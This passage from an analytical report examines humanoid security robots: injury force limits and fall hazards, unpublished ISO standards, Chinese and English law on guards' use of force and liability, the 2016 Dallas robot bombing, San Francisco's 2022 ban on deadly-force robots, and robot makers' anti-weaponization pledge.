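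The kick to a boy's abdomen in Xinjiang reportedly had a force of 100 newtons, which is within both limits for the abdomen and less than half the limit for a short impact. An adult might hardly have minded it, but the boy crouched in pain. The limits were not meant for small children, and the reported force is doubtful. A more realistic estimate is several hundred newtons, which would exceed the limit for adults too. On the face, a force of 100 newtons would be about 50% over the limit.

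Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive the formula by treating the body part as a spring that the robot compresses:

v = (F ÷ √k) × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here v is the highest permitted speed at impact, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m₁ and m₂ are the portions of the robot's and the person's mass that take part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's portion as half its moving mass plus its load, or 35 kg for a 70 kg humanoid carrying nothing. For an adult's chest, it uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. These values limit the robot's speed on hitting the chest to 0.41 metres per second, less than a third of walking pace. The estimate of the robot's mass is crude for a machine that walks, but using the full 70 kg only lowers the limit to 0.35 metres per second.

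A kick involves less mass, so the formula allows a higher speed, 1.3 metres per second for a 3 kg foot hitting an adult's abdomen. At the 5 metres per second assumed earlier for the kick in Xinjiang, the peak force would be about 835 newtons, almost four times the limit.

### Why cutting the power is dangerous

When someone presses the emergency stop on a typical factory arm, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. It can still trap a hand, but it won't fall over because its base is bolted to the floor. Safety engineers can therefore usually assume that a robot is safer without power.

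This assumption doesn't hold for a standing humanoid, which needs its motors to stay upright. It can collapse when somebody presses the button, like the AgiBot robot whose joints go slack.

Consider a robot that weighs 70 kg, stands 1.8 metres tall and has its centre of mass at 0.9 metres. The energy released when it falls flat is

E = mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules.

If it topples like a rigid rod with its feet in place, its head reaches the ground at

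v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8) ≈ 7.3 metres per second,

or 26 km/h. An object dropped from the same height would land at only 5.9 metres per second. The head of a toppling rod lands faster because the lower parts fall a shorter distance and pass some of their energy on to the top.

The chest limit for a short impact corresponds to about 1.6 joules of energy in the compressed tissue, and the fall releases almost 400 times as much. A standing person who gets pushed aside would absorb only a fraction of the fall's energy. Someone lying on the floor can't move away and would absorb more, which is a serious problem for a robot guard that bends over an injured person or a suspect.

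A falling robot can hurt a child before it reaches the ground. If the child is 1.1 metres tall and stands a metre away, the robot hits the child's head at about 3 metres per second, with an effective mass of about 34 kg. The whole fall takes about 1.3 seconds from a lean of 5 degrees, so an alert adult could step aside but a toddler probably wouldn't.

A real robot with slack joints would probably fold at the knees and hips. Its head would land more slowly and closer to its feet, though the fall would still release the same energy. A rigid fall is worse for bystanders because it can reach people 1.8 metres away. Anyone following Unitree's advice to stay two to three metres from the H2-X would be out of range.

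AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) notes that users of two-legged robots currently bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls. For a security company, that risk would include injuries to visitors who never agreed to stand next to the robot.

One solution is for the robot to lower itself to the ground before its power goes off. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics has built a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base, so it is much less likely to fall over.

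This may work well in a warehouse, but an attacker could disable a guard robot that has the same reflex by walking up to it. A controlled descent also needs working motors, sensors and balance software. If one of these has failed, or a leg has come off as in Hangzhou, the robot may be unable to kneel. It might therefore need a second button that cuts the power immediately, and staff would have to choose between the two buttons under pressure.

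### The planned standard for balancing robots

ISO's draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms.

MTA, a British manufacturing association, invited comments on the proposal in spring 2025. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, when experts from the national bodies review it. A wider vote normally follows, and often a final draft. ISO had not published the standard or announced a date by September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a French trade magazine's guide.

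The draft standard is limited to industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It would therefore not apply in a shopping centre, a hotel lobby or the street in Unitree's launch video. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated guard even in a factory.

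An autonomous humanoid that patrols a closed warehouse at night could fall within the draft's scope. Most of the people it met would be trained employees, but its job would be to find intruders. The draft covers hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a break-in is foreseeable, but the published scope doesn't mention force against intruders. ISO plans a second part on installing these robots in particular workplaces, which might be a better place to address the use of force.

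### Rules for robots in public

ISO 13482 is more relevant to a lobby because it covers service robots, which work outside factories and often among the public. The current edition, from 2014, is for personal care robots. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the standard to professional and commercial robots. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published the revision by September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique.

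ISO's 2024 draft of the revision has sections on falls, collisions, loss of power and autonomous decisions. It also warns that data from two other standards, one on how fast people approach machines and one on body dimensions, may not suit children and elderly people. A robot that calculates its stopping distance from an adult's walking speed could stop too late for a running child.

The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second). A robot guard within that limit could still keep pace with the running attacker from the earlier example. Unitree's August record of 12.66 metres per second is more than twice the limit.

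The draft also excludes "military or public force application robots". The phrase most naturally refers to police and other state forces, so a robot that uses force for a private company might still be covered. The draft applies to robots with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope. A humanoid that both gives directions and confronts burglars might therefore have to meet the standard, at least for giving directions.

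The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can usually show that they comply with it by following a standard the EU has recognised for that purpose. No such standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid, as Le Fil Robotique points out, so a manufacturer would have to make more of the safety case itself. Buyers also need to define where the robot will work and whom it will meet, since the same humanoid can fall under different standards in a factory and a lobby.

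In early 2026, China published a national framework of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body), with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. Such a framework is mainly a plan for the standards that committees should write, so it doesn't limit how hard a robot may push a shopper. The Chinese engineer Zhou Di called for compulsory torque limits at shows, which suggests that organisers didn't yet have to apply any.

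Another new international standard tests how walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Such tests could help a buyer check the claim that a humanoid can patrol a whole building, but a robot that handles stairs well can still injure someone.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer dealt with standards. Engineers may therefore develop ways to soften a humanoid's fall before there is agreement on how soft a fall must be.

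### Hurting someone on purpose

All these standards are meant to prevent harmful contact, but a robot that stops an attacker by force has to make such contact deliberately. A punch to the chest would count as a malfunction under the force limits, even if the robot was doing its job as a bodyguard.

None of these standards provides for such a robot.

| Standard | Status in autumn 2026 | Public places | Force against an attacker |
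|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | New edition published in 2025 | No | Law enforcement excluded |
| ISO 25785-1 | Unpublished draft | No | No provision in its scope |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current, revision unpublished | Yes | "Public force" robots excluded from the draft revision |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) excludes law enforcement, so whoever builds a police robot can't use the standard to show that it is safe. The exclusion doesn't ban or approve police robots.

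The draft of ISO 13482 requires manufacturers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and classifies a force as hazardous if it creates an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer that wanted its robot to punch burglars could call the punch "allowed contact", which the draft defines as any contact that the manufacturer permits, but that wouldn't make the risk acceptable.

Safety standards can cover robots that injure people deliberately. Surgical robots cut people on purpose, and they have standards. But a surgeon decides where to cut, the patient has normally agreed to the operation, and it is meant to help the patient. An attacker hasn't agreed to be injured and will be moving.

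A standard for robot guards could set a ceiling on force between the levels that cause pain and injury. The 2022 experiment suggests there is a gap between the two, at least for healthy adults in a laboratory. The ceiling would have to be lower for a frail person, and the robot would need to recognise frailty, even in the dark. A drunk or frightened attacker might also ignore the pain and carry on. A ceiling would limit only how hard the robot could hit, so somebody would still have to judge whether it needed to hit anyone.

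### Guarding without hitting

A guard robot could avoid most of these problems by never striking anyone. It could instead sound an alarm, switch on a bright light, call the police and lock a door by radio. Loud noise and strong light can also injure people, and ISO's draft has requirements for both, but a manufacturer can measure them before deploying the robot. However, a wheeled robot or a wall-mounted box can do these tasks too.

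Blocking a doorway makes better use of a body. If the robot stands still and an attacker runs into it, the attacker has caused the collision. But a 70 kg humanoid is surprisingly easy to push over. Suppose someone pushes it at a height of 1.2 metres, and its heels are 10 cm behind its centre of mass. It starts to tip at

F = 70 × 9.81 × 0.1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 57 newtons,

about the force needed to hold up a 6 kg bag. If it braces one foot 40 cm behind its centre of mass, it can resist about 230 newtons. An 80 kg adult whose shoes grip the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 can push with up to 390. A heavy wheeled robot with a wide base would make a better barrier, and a locked door better still.

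A stronger robot would again exceed the force limits, because to hold back a push of 390 newtons it must push back equally hard, with almost three times the force allowed for sustained pressure on the chest. This pressure is easier to justify than a blow because the attacker can end it by stepping back. It becomes much harder to justify if a crowd is pushing from behind or the robot is blocking the way out of a fire.

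In an open space, the robot would have to stand between the attacker and the victim, but standing still would achieve almost nothing. If the two people are 3 metres apart and the robot is halfway between them, an attacker who passes half a metre to one side of it walks only 16 cm further.

The robot has to keep moving to stay between the attacker and the victim, and it can move more slowly if it stays close to the victim. If it is half a metre from the victim and the attacker circles at 1.5 metres, the robot needs to move only a third as fast as the attacker. An attacker circling at 3 metres per second would force it to move at 1 metre per second, within arm's reach of the victim. The highest speed at which it is allowed to bump into an adult's chest is 0.41 metres per second, less than half that. Soft padding would allow a higher speed by spreading the force and lengthening the impact, but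 the robot could still fall on the victim.

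## China's rules for human security guards

Unlike the safety standards, Chinese law provides for deliberately hitting someone, at least when a human does it. Private guards in China work under the Regulation on the Administration of Security and Guarding Services, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2009 as Decree No. 564. It took effect on 1 January 2010. The State Council amended it in 2020 and 2022 without changing the rules on force. The 2022 amendment was part of a single decision that changed 14 regulations, mainly to simplify business licensing.

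*Regulation on the Administration of Security and Guarding Services* (2009), a summary by the Swiss inspection company SGS, describes abuses that preceded the regulation. A shoe factory in Shandong reportedly body-searched more than 7,000 employees between 2005 and 2008. In 2009, guards at a clothing factory beat a woman who had stopped working and demanded her wages. Cases like these help explain why so much of the regulation restricts what guards can do.

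### Who may be a guard

Under Article 16, guards must be Chinese citizens aged at least 18, healthy and of good character, with at least a junior high school education. They must pass an examination held by the city police, who record their fingerprints and other biological data before issuing a certificate. Article 17 excludes certain people, including anyone convicted of an intentional crime.

The authorities still enforce these rules. 凤凰网's *治理物业服务突出问题！新余通报7起典型案例* (2026) reports that inspectors in Xinyu, in Jiangxi province, found an unqualified man guarding a housing estate in August 2026. 凤凰网 reported in October that police in nearby Yingtan had warned two property companies for using uncertified guards and ordered them to correct this. The police acted under Article 42, which also allows fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan in serious cases.

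Article 42 penalises companies for hiring unqualified people, so a robot doesn't count as an uncertified guard even though it can't qualify for a certificate. An H2-X in a lobby would more naturally count as equipment, like a camera. Under Article 25, technical products used in guarding must meet quality requirements, and surveillance equipment must not infringe anyone's privacy. This reading is an inference, since the State Council wrote the regulation long before anyone offered humanoids as guards.

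It is also unclear whether a company that rented out robots without any guards would need a security licence. Article 2 describes services that guards provide, and Shenzhen's 2008 guard rules refer to protection by human guards. But the national definition also includes bodyguards and technical security services, according to *Regulations on Security Services*, a note by the law firm Troutman. The police could therefore argue that the regulation covers a robot bodyguard. It probably wouldn't apply to a family that bought one for its own home, because it covers companies and organisations.

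### What guards may do

Article 29 allows guards to check the documents of people entering, register vehicles and goods, patrol, and monitor alarms. They must promptly stop offences in the area they guard. If they can't, they must call the police and protect the scene.

Article 30 forbids guards from restricting anyone's freedom, searching their body, or insulting or beating them. Guards also may not confiscate documents or belongings, help collect debts, or use or threaten violence to settle a dispute.

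Guards must therefore stop an offence without beating the offender, which is sometimes impossible. They can shout, stand in a doorway or pull the victim away. If only force will work, they have to rely on everyone's right to defend themselves and others. That right comes from laws passed by the national legislature, which outrank a State Council regulation, so Article 30 can't take it away.

The same applies to holding a thief. Article 84 of the Criminal Procedure Law allows any citizen to seize someone caught committing a crime and hand them over to the authorities. This covers a guard who holds a thief for ten minutes until the police arrive, but not one who locks him in a storeroom overnight. A robot isn't a citizen, so its owner would have to argue that the seizure was the owner's own act.

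Article 31 gives guards the right to refuse illegal orders, and their employer may not dismiss them or cut their pay for refusing. This protects the professional conscience that the TMTPost columnist feared robots would lack. A manufacturer could program a robot to refuse some orders, but the regulation doesn't require this.

Guard companies must also keep their video recordings for at least 30 days. A robot's recordings could show what happened in the seconds before it struck someone, but 30 days may be too short to settle a dispute. The family of the girl kicked in Xiangyang spent nine months arguing about compensation.

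### How much force is lawful

Chinese law has two defences for people who cause harm in an emergency. Justifiable defence covers harm to an attacker, such as breaking a knifeman's arm. The other, literally "emergency avoidance", covers harm to someone else's interests, such as breaking a stranger's window to escape the knifeman, when there is no other way to avert a danger. English translations often call it "necessity", but it is different from the test of whether force was necessary.

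| Defence | Criminal Law | Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| Justifiable defence | Article 20: a crime only if the force clearly exceeds the necessary limit and causes major harm | Article 181: the defender pays part of the damage if the force exceeds the necessary limit and causes undue harm |
| Emergency avoidance | Article 21: a crime if the action exceeds the necessary limit and causes undue harm | Article 182: whoever caused the danger pays, but the person who acted pays a share if the action was improper or excessive |

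A defender can therefore owe compensation without having committed a crime. In 2020, China's highest court, chief prosecutors and police ministry issued guidelines that define "major harm" as serious injury or death. A guard who unnecessarily breaks a shoplifter's finger while stopping a theft might escape prosecution, but the guard's employer could still have to compensate the shoplifter.

A guard can claim justifiable defence only against an unlawful attack that is in progress. Under the guidelines, an attack has begun once it creates a real and urgent danger, so the guard doesn't have to wait to be struck. Courts should consider the situation as the defender faced it at the time, and shouldn't require the response to match the attack closely.

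The rule gives especially strong protection to people facing deadly violence. Under the third paragraph of Article 20, someone who resists an armed assault, robbery, kidnapping or similar violent crime isn't criminally liable even if the attacker dies. In Kunshan in 2018, a man attacked a cyclist, Yu Haiming, with a long knife but dropped it. Yu grabbed the knife, stabbed him several times and chased him towards his car. The man died, and the authorities treated the killing as justifiable defence. They considered the attack still in progress because the man might have been fetching another weapon.

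Under Article 3 of the law on public security penalties, police can fine people or detain them for a few days for violence too minor to be a crime. Since January 2026, Article 19 of the revised law has exempted people who stop an unlawful attack, unless they clearly go too far and cause considerable harm.

### When the product is at fault

If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer is liable under Article 1202 of the Civil Code even if it wasn't careless. Under Article 1203, the victim can also claim compensation from the seller. The 2018 version of the Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property, or a failure to meet a compulsory safety standard where one exists for the product.

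The victim has to show that the product had a defect that caused the injury. This is fairly easy if a robot's leg comes off and hits someone, but if its neural network mistakes an umbrella for a knife, the victim may need the manufacturer's own data to prove the defect. The manufacturer's lawyer could also argue that every recognition system makes some mistakes, so a single error doesn't make the danger unreasonable.

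A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect didn't exist when it sold the product, or that nobody could have discovered it with the science of the time. The first defence would be easier if the owner had altered the robot's software. The second would be difficult for Unitree, which admits in its draft prospectus that humanoids' decision-making is still immature.

Unitree could also cite its advice to stay two to three metres away. That might help against an owner who ignored the advice, but it would be a weak defence against a bystander who had never read it. A lawyer could use the launch video as evidence of how the company expected buyers to use a "guardian".

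### The knifeman, three times

In one version of the knife scene, the man runs at the woman. The guard knocks him down, breaking his arm, and in the process knocks over a passer-by, who breaks a hip. The table gives the likely answers for three kinds of guard. An asterisk marks a lawyer's inference rather than settled law.

| | Human guard | Robot with a remote operator | Robot acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
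| Whose act is it? | The guard's | The operator's* | Probably that of whoever deployed it* |
| Who judges that force is needed? | The guard, on the spot | The operator, through a camera | Nobody at the time |
| Who pays if the force was unjustified? | The guard's employer | The operator's employer*, or the manufacturer if a defect caused the injury | The manufacturer if the robot was defective, or the deployer if careless* |

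**With a human guard**, the attacker would almost certainly get no compensation for his injured arm, since the guard was stopping an armed assault. But if the attacker drops the knife and lies still, and the guard then kicks him in the head, the guard may have committed a crime because the attack was already over. Only the guard could go to prison for it. The employer would have to compensate the attacker under Article 46 of the guard regulation, and could reclaim the money from the guard if the guard acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

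The passer-by is in a different position because she didn't attack anyone. If the guard couldn't have saved the woman without hitting the passer-by, this may be emergency avoidance, in which case the knifeman must pay for her hip injury because he caused the danger. If he has no money, she would do better to argue that the guard could have gone round her, which would make the employer liable for at least part of the damage.

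**If a remote operator controls the robot**, a person still decides whether to use force, and the robot would be a tool, like a guard's stick. The operator could probably claim justifiable defence, because the Criminal Law doesn't require a defender to be in the same place as the attacker.

The operator would have less time to respond than a guard on the scene. If the video and the command take 0.2 seconds to travel and the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react, an attacker running at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres before the robot begins to move, and may have dropped his knife by then. Any judgment of the operator based on the situation at the time should consider what was on the screen, including the delay. However, a company that knew about the delay and still used the robot for split-second interventions would have trouble calling the result an accident.

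The operator would probably also need a guard's certificate, because anyone who patrols and stops offences through a robot is doing a guard's job. If so, a Chinese company couldn't hire cheaper operators abroad, since Article 16 requires guards to be Chinese citizens. Letting one person supervise ten robots, as in the earlier cost comparison, would also be risky, because that person couldn't judge both cases if two robots reported an attack at the same moment.

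Some robots would combine operator and software control. An operator might press a button marked "protect", and the software would then select a push or a kick. The operator would decide to intervene, but the software would determine the amount of force, so a court might have to examine the two separately.

When a robot acts alone, no person at the scene can be blamed or excused. The Civil Code recognises people, legal entities such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. The Criminal Law punishes people and organisations. A robot is none of these, so it cannot commit an assault or claim justifiable defence.

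The nearest parallel in Chinese criminal law is a defensive device installed in advance, such as spikes on a wall. Chinese legal textbooks generally accept that such a device can count as justifiable defence if it harms only a real attacker, during the attack, and within the necessary limit. Someone who puts an electric fence where passers-by can touch it may commit a serious crime. A lawyer could argue that the robot's blow was the deployer's act of defence, prepared earlier and carried out during the attack.

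A robot fits this theory better than a fence in one respect, because it can in principle distinguish an attacker from a cleaner. But it moves among people who have no reason to expect danger, while the spikes stay on the wall. If it knocked down the cleaner, this would not be justifiable defence, because there would have been no attack.

A human guard can make the same mistake. Chinese lawyers call this "imagined defence", and a guard who made an understandable error may have committed no crime. An owner of an autonomous robot would find it harder to use this excuse. The robot in the earlier lobby example intervened against about 36 harmless people a year. An owner who knew this figure couldn't say that the 36th injury was unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which visitor would be hurt. Better testing would give the company a more precise estimate of how many innocent people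 its robot will hurt.

The owner might also be liable to the passer-by for deploying the robot carelessly. Under Article 1198, shopping centres, hotels and similar businesses must take reasonable care of people on their premises. But a court couldn't simply apply the strict rules for dog owners to robot owners, because Article 1166 allows liability without fault only where a law provides for it.

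### Scholars and new rules

Chinese scholars have debated machine responsibility for years. Liu Xianquan, a criminal law professor in Shanghai, has argued that a future robot that formed intentions beyond its programming could itself be criminally responsible. Others, such as the law professor Liu Yanhong, have criticised such work as speculation about machines that don't exist. The dispute doesn't need to be settled for the H2-X, because no public evidence suggests that it forms intentions. Punishing it would also achieve little, since its owner would pay any fine.

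China's recent rules for humanoids do not appear to specify who pays when a robot guard injures an attacker, or to give the robot any power to use force. Hangzhou's regulation on embodied-AI robots, in force since May 2025, is mainly meant to promote the industry. The permit system for robot shows in Beijing's economic development zone and the 2026 national framework of standards are about safety.

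Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on self-driving cars is a more useful model. If a driverless, fully autonomous car is responsible for an accident, its owner or manager compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. Under a similar rule for robots, the passer-by with the broken hip would not have to investigate a neural network to get compensation. Owners would also have a strong reason to insure their robots and avoid buying unreliable ones.

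### Guards in England

Guards in England need a licence for many jobs but have no special right to use force. Rocket Lawyer, a commercial legal-services site, describes a guard as "simply a civilian like anybody else" whose main job is to observe and deter. Section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone to use force that is reasonable in the circumstances to prevent a crime.

English courts first ask what the defender honestly believed was happening, and then whether the force would have been reasonable if that belief were true. A guard who honestly mistook a telephone for a knife can therefore be acquitted. An autonomous robot has no such belief to examine. Its software may have assigned the telephone a 70% probability of being a knife, but somebody had to choose the percentage at which the robot would strike. In both countries, the argument would probably be about whether that choice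 was reasonable.

### A guard that needn't fear for its life

Some defenders of robot guards might say that a machine could use less force than a person. People who fear for their lives hit hard, early and often, and may not notice that the danger has passed. Because a robot has no life to lose, it could shield the victim with its arms until the police arrived, even if it was stabbed several times, and its owner would only have to pay for repairs.

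The law supports part of this argument. If a burglar attacks a robot in an empty warehouse, only property is in danger, so the broader right to self-defense against deadly violence doesn't apply. Protecting an expensive humanoid from damage doesn't justify crippling a man. The robot could retreat and keep filming, even if it were damaged. A human guard in the same warehouse could fight back much harder, because the burglar would be threatening a person's life.

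In the knife scene, however, the woman's life is in danger. The force needed to save her depends on the attacker, the distance and the available alternatives. The robot can risk its own destruction, but this helps only if it gives the robot another way to protect her. A robot strong enough to stand still and absorb the attack might not need to hit anyone. But a humanoid is easy to push over, which would leave the woman unprotected. A weak robot might therefore have to strike earlier and harder than a strong one to protect her.

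Under the 2020 guidelines, courts should also make allowances for defenders who panic and misjudge whether an attack has started or ended. Yu Haiming benefited from similar leniency. An engineer who sets a robot's rules months earlier cannot claim to have panicked. A court could reasonably expect that robot to stop when the knife hits the ground, although no Chinese law yet requires it to meet a stricter standard than a person.

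The argument therefore supports a stricter limit on force for robots than for human guards, rather than permission to use robots against people. A manufacturer that makes this argument should be willing to build that limit into the robot. But Unitree's video shows kicks that dent car doors, and a robot that never needs to protect itself has little use for such kicks.

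## Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco, and the makers' pledge of 2022

Police in the United States have already killed a man with a robot. People decided to use the robot and steered it, so the case is not a precedent for a robot that picks its own targets. It is still the clearest example of how American authorities have treated the use of deadly force by robot.

### The bomb in Dallas

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police after a protest in Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine more, along with two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Officers cornered him on the second floor of a community college and negotiated by telephone for several hours without success.

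The police then attached a pound (0.45 kg) of C4, a plastic explosive, to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to Johnson and set off the charge. KFYO, a Texas radio station, called this a first for an American police department.

David Brown, the police chief, said he made the decision because negotiations had failed. FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* adds that his command staff agreed. Brown also said the other options would have put officers in grave danger. Storming the building would have meant approaching a trained soldier who had just shot 14 officers. Waiting was less risky as long as Johnson stayed cornered, but the police couldn't be sure he would.

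At a news conference, Brown said that Johnson had "already killed us in a grave way". Defensive force has to be aimed at preventing what an attacker may still do, so those deaths couldn't justify the bomb by themselves. But they were strong evidence of what Johnson would do to the next officer who came within range.

In January 2018, a grand jury, the panel that decides whether a criminal case can go ahead, declined to charge the officers. Prosecutors must take every police shooting to a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*, so the review doesn't mean that anyone suspected a crime. The decision also doesn't mean that a court approved of robots carrying bombs. KUT, a public radio station in Austin, reported that the authorities withheld the transcripts of the negotiations. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether more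 talking might have worked, which is the main question in deciding whether the killing was necessary.

### San Francisco changes its mind

Brown made his decision without a written policy on killing people with robots. Six years later, San Francisco's police proposed one. A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires local politicians to approve how their police use certain military-style equipment, including remotely controlled ground robots. San Francisco's police had 17 of these robots, five of which were broken.

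The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital rights group, published San Francisco's draft policy before the vote. The draft would have allowed deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and "outweighs any other force option available to SFPD". Read literally, this makes little sense, because a risk can't outweigh an option. The city's Board of Supervisors replaced the phrase with a clearer test when it approved the policy on 29 November 2022, and removed the permission to use deadly force a week later.

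| Version | When a robot could use deadly force | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | When a risk to life was imminent and outweighed other force options | Not stated in the passage |
| 29 November | When a risk to life was imminent and officers had tried or evaluated the alternatives and found them insufficient | The chief or one of two senior deputies |
| 6 December | Never | Nobody |

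The November version covered both of the usual tests for the use of force: proportionality, by requiring an imminent risk to life, and necessity, by requiring a check on alternatives. But officers did not have to try the alternatives, only evaluate them, so much would have depended on how carefully they did that in an emergency.

According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building and incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person inside. The police had no plans to give the robots guns. The police chief, William Scott, called using explosives a last resort and said the city needed the option in case of mass violence.

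Dean Preston, one of the three supervisors who voted against the policy, said there was "zero showing of necessity" (NBC Palm Springs, 2022). The police could cite Dallas, but their statement mentions no San Francisco case in which an armed robot would have saved a life.

EFF worried that police use of armed robots would gradually expand. The draft allowed police to take robots to arrests, searches and "critical incidents", so EFF argued that officers could bring armed ones to all of these, and perhaps to protests. The limit on deadly force would still have applied, but the concern is reasonable because a weapon already at the scene is easier to use than one that somebody has to fetch.

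### The votes on 6 December

The policy passed its first vote 8 to 3. After a week of protest, five of the eight supporters changed sides. One of them, Gordon Mar, had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent the policy would set for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force by Police* (2022).

The reversal took two attempts, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022). Supervisor Aaron Peskin first proposed deleting the changes made in November, and the motion passed 6 to 5. That deletion alone would apparently have restored the looser draft. The supervisors unanimously cancelled the vote, and Peskin tried again with an added sentence that banned robots as a deadly force option. This version passed 8 to 3.

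All 11 supervisors then approved the amended policy, which also covered the rest of the police equipment. Three of them had opposed the ban but voted for the package that contained it. The unanimous final vote probably explains why the Associated Press described the ban as unanimous in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022).

The supervisors also sent a copy of the robot section back to a committee, so they could have returned to the question. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still contains the ban: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." In June 2026 the board voted 11 to 0 to let the police keep using the equipment, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026).

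The ban covers only deadly force. In their 2022 statement, the police classified the explosive charge as an intermediate force option unless it caused serious injury or death, so a future chief could argue that the ban doesn't cover a charge meant only to disorient someone. The ban is even less likely to cover a robot that punches or pins a suspect, because officers don't usually class a punch as deadly force. The city's general rules on police force would still apply.

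Officers in San Francisco used small throwable robots seven times in 2025, to find suspects during searches and other dangerous operations, and nobody was hurt, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They used the other robots only for training. One year of such use doesn't refute Scott, who wanted the option for very rare events. If a city could expect such an attack once in a hundred years, the chance of a single year without one would be about 99%.

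### When the robot would choose

The Dallas police used the robot only to get the explosive close to Johnson without exposing an officer. Brown and his staff had already decided who the target was, whether he was still dangerous and whether anything milder would work. An autonomous robot would have to make all of these decisions itself.

Brown also made his decision about one man, after hours of negotiation and the deaths of five officers. Engineers who program a robot to attack people decide in advance for everyone it might encounter. They can describe the kind of person it should stop, but they can't know that a particular man has a toy knife and is filming a student project.

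San Francisco's November policy would have required a senior officer to approve a robot's use of force against a person. That could work in a siege that lasts for hours, but not in Unitree's knife scene. If reaching the officer took one minute, a man running at 5 metres per second could cover 300 metres. A robot bodyguard would need permission before the attack began, so the permission would in effect be a general rule.

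As a compromise, the software could raise the alarm and a person could approve each intervention. In the earlier lobby example, the robot singled out about 36 harmless visitors a year and one real attacker. If the person caught 90% of the mistakes, the robot would act against only about four harmless people a year. But if each check took two seconds, a running attacker would cover 10 metres before the robot moved. The person might also start to approve requests without looking properly, or reject them all after a long series of false alarms.

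Even careful approval would cover only the start of a fight. Detonating a bomb takes one decision, but holding a struggling man requires constant changes in force. If a neural network sends new targets to the joints 50 times a second, it does so 500 times in a ten-second struggle, and nobody can approve each of them. A person could stop the robot with a button, but the software would still determine how hard it squeezed.

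Investigators could ask Brown why he had ruled out waiting, but with an autonomous robot they would have to question the people who trained and tested the software, perhaps years after they finished that work.

### What the robot makers promised

On 6 October 2022, eight weeks before San Francisco's first vote, six robot makers published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, videos had shown robots from some of these companies turned into weapons.

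The companies promised in their letter not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them (Michigan Tech, 2022). They added that "we will not support others to do so". They also asked everyone in the field not to "build, authorize, support, or enable the attachment of weaponry" to such robots (Robotics and Automation News, *Open letter*).

The promise is voluntary, and the letter sets no penalty for breaking it. The companies also wrote that they did not object to existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

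Companies can also change their minds about such limits. EFF cites Skydio, an American maker of police drones that did not sign the letter. When asked on a podcast about the company's supposed restrictions on arming its drones for the military, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said he had "gotten some things wrong".

### Does a fighting robot break the promise?

The companies didn't define "weaponize" in the passages above, but in a sentence quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned about "adding weapons to robots" that are widely available and can reach places where people live and work. An H2-X that kicks an attacker has nothing added to it, so on the most natural reading of the letter, Unitree can sell such a robot without breaking the pledge.

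The best argument against this reading is that the promise also covers software. A leg is for walking, but a program that teaches it to kick a person in the chest is only useful for hitting people. If Unitree wrote such a program, a critic could fairly say that the company had turned the robot itself into a weapon. Unitree could reply that its robots perform the same kicks on stage as entertainment. That reply works for a kung fu routine, but it would be much weaker for software that looked for an attacker and aimed at him.

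A robot that fights is harder to reconcile with the spirit of the letter. The companies feared that "untrustworthy people" could use robots "to threaten, harm, or intimidate", according to SiliconANGLE's *Leading robotics companies say they don’t want their technologies to be weaponized* (2022). A malicious buyer could do all three with a kicking humanoid, without attaching a weapon. Wide availability increases the risk. San Francisco paid about $268,000 for one of its larger bomb robots, and only officers who complete a six-week FBI course may operate it. An ordinary H2 is listed at $29,900, about a ninth of that price.

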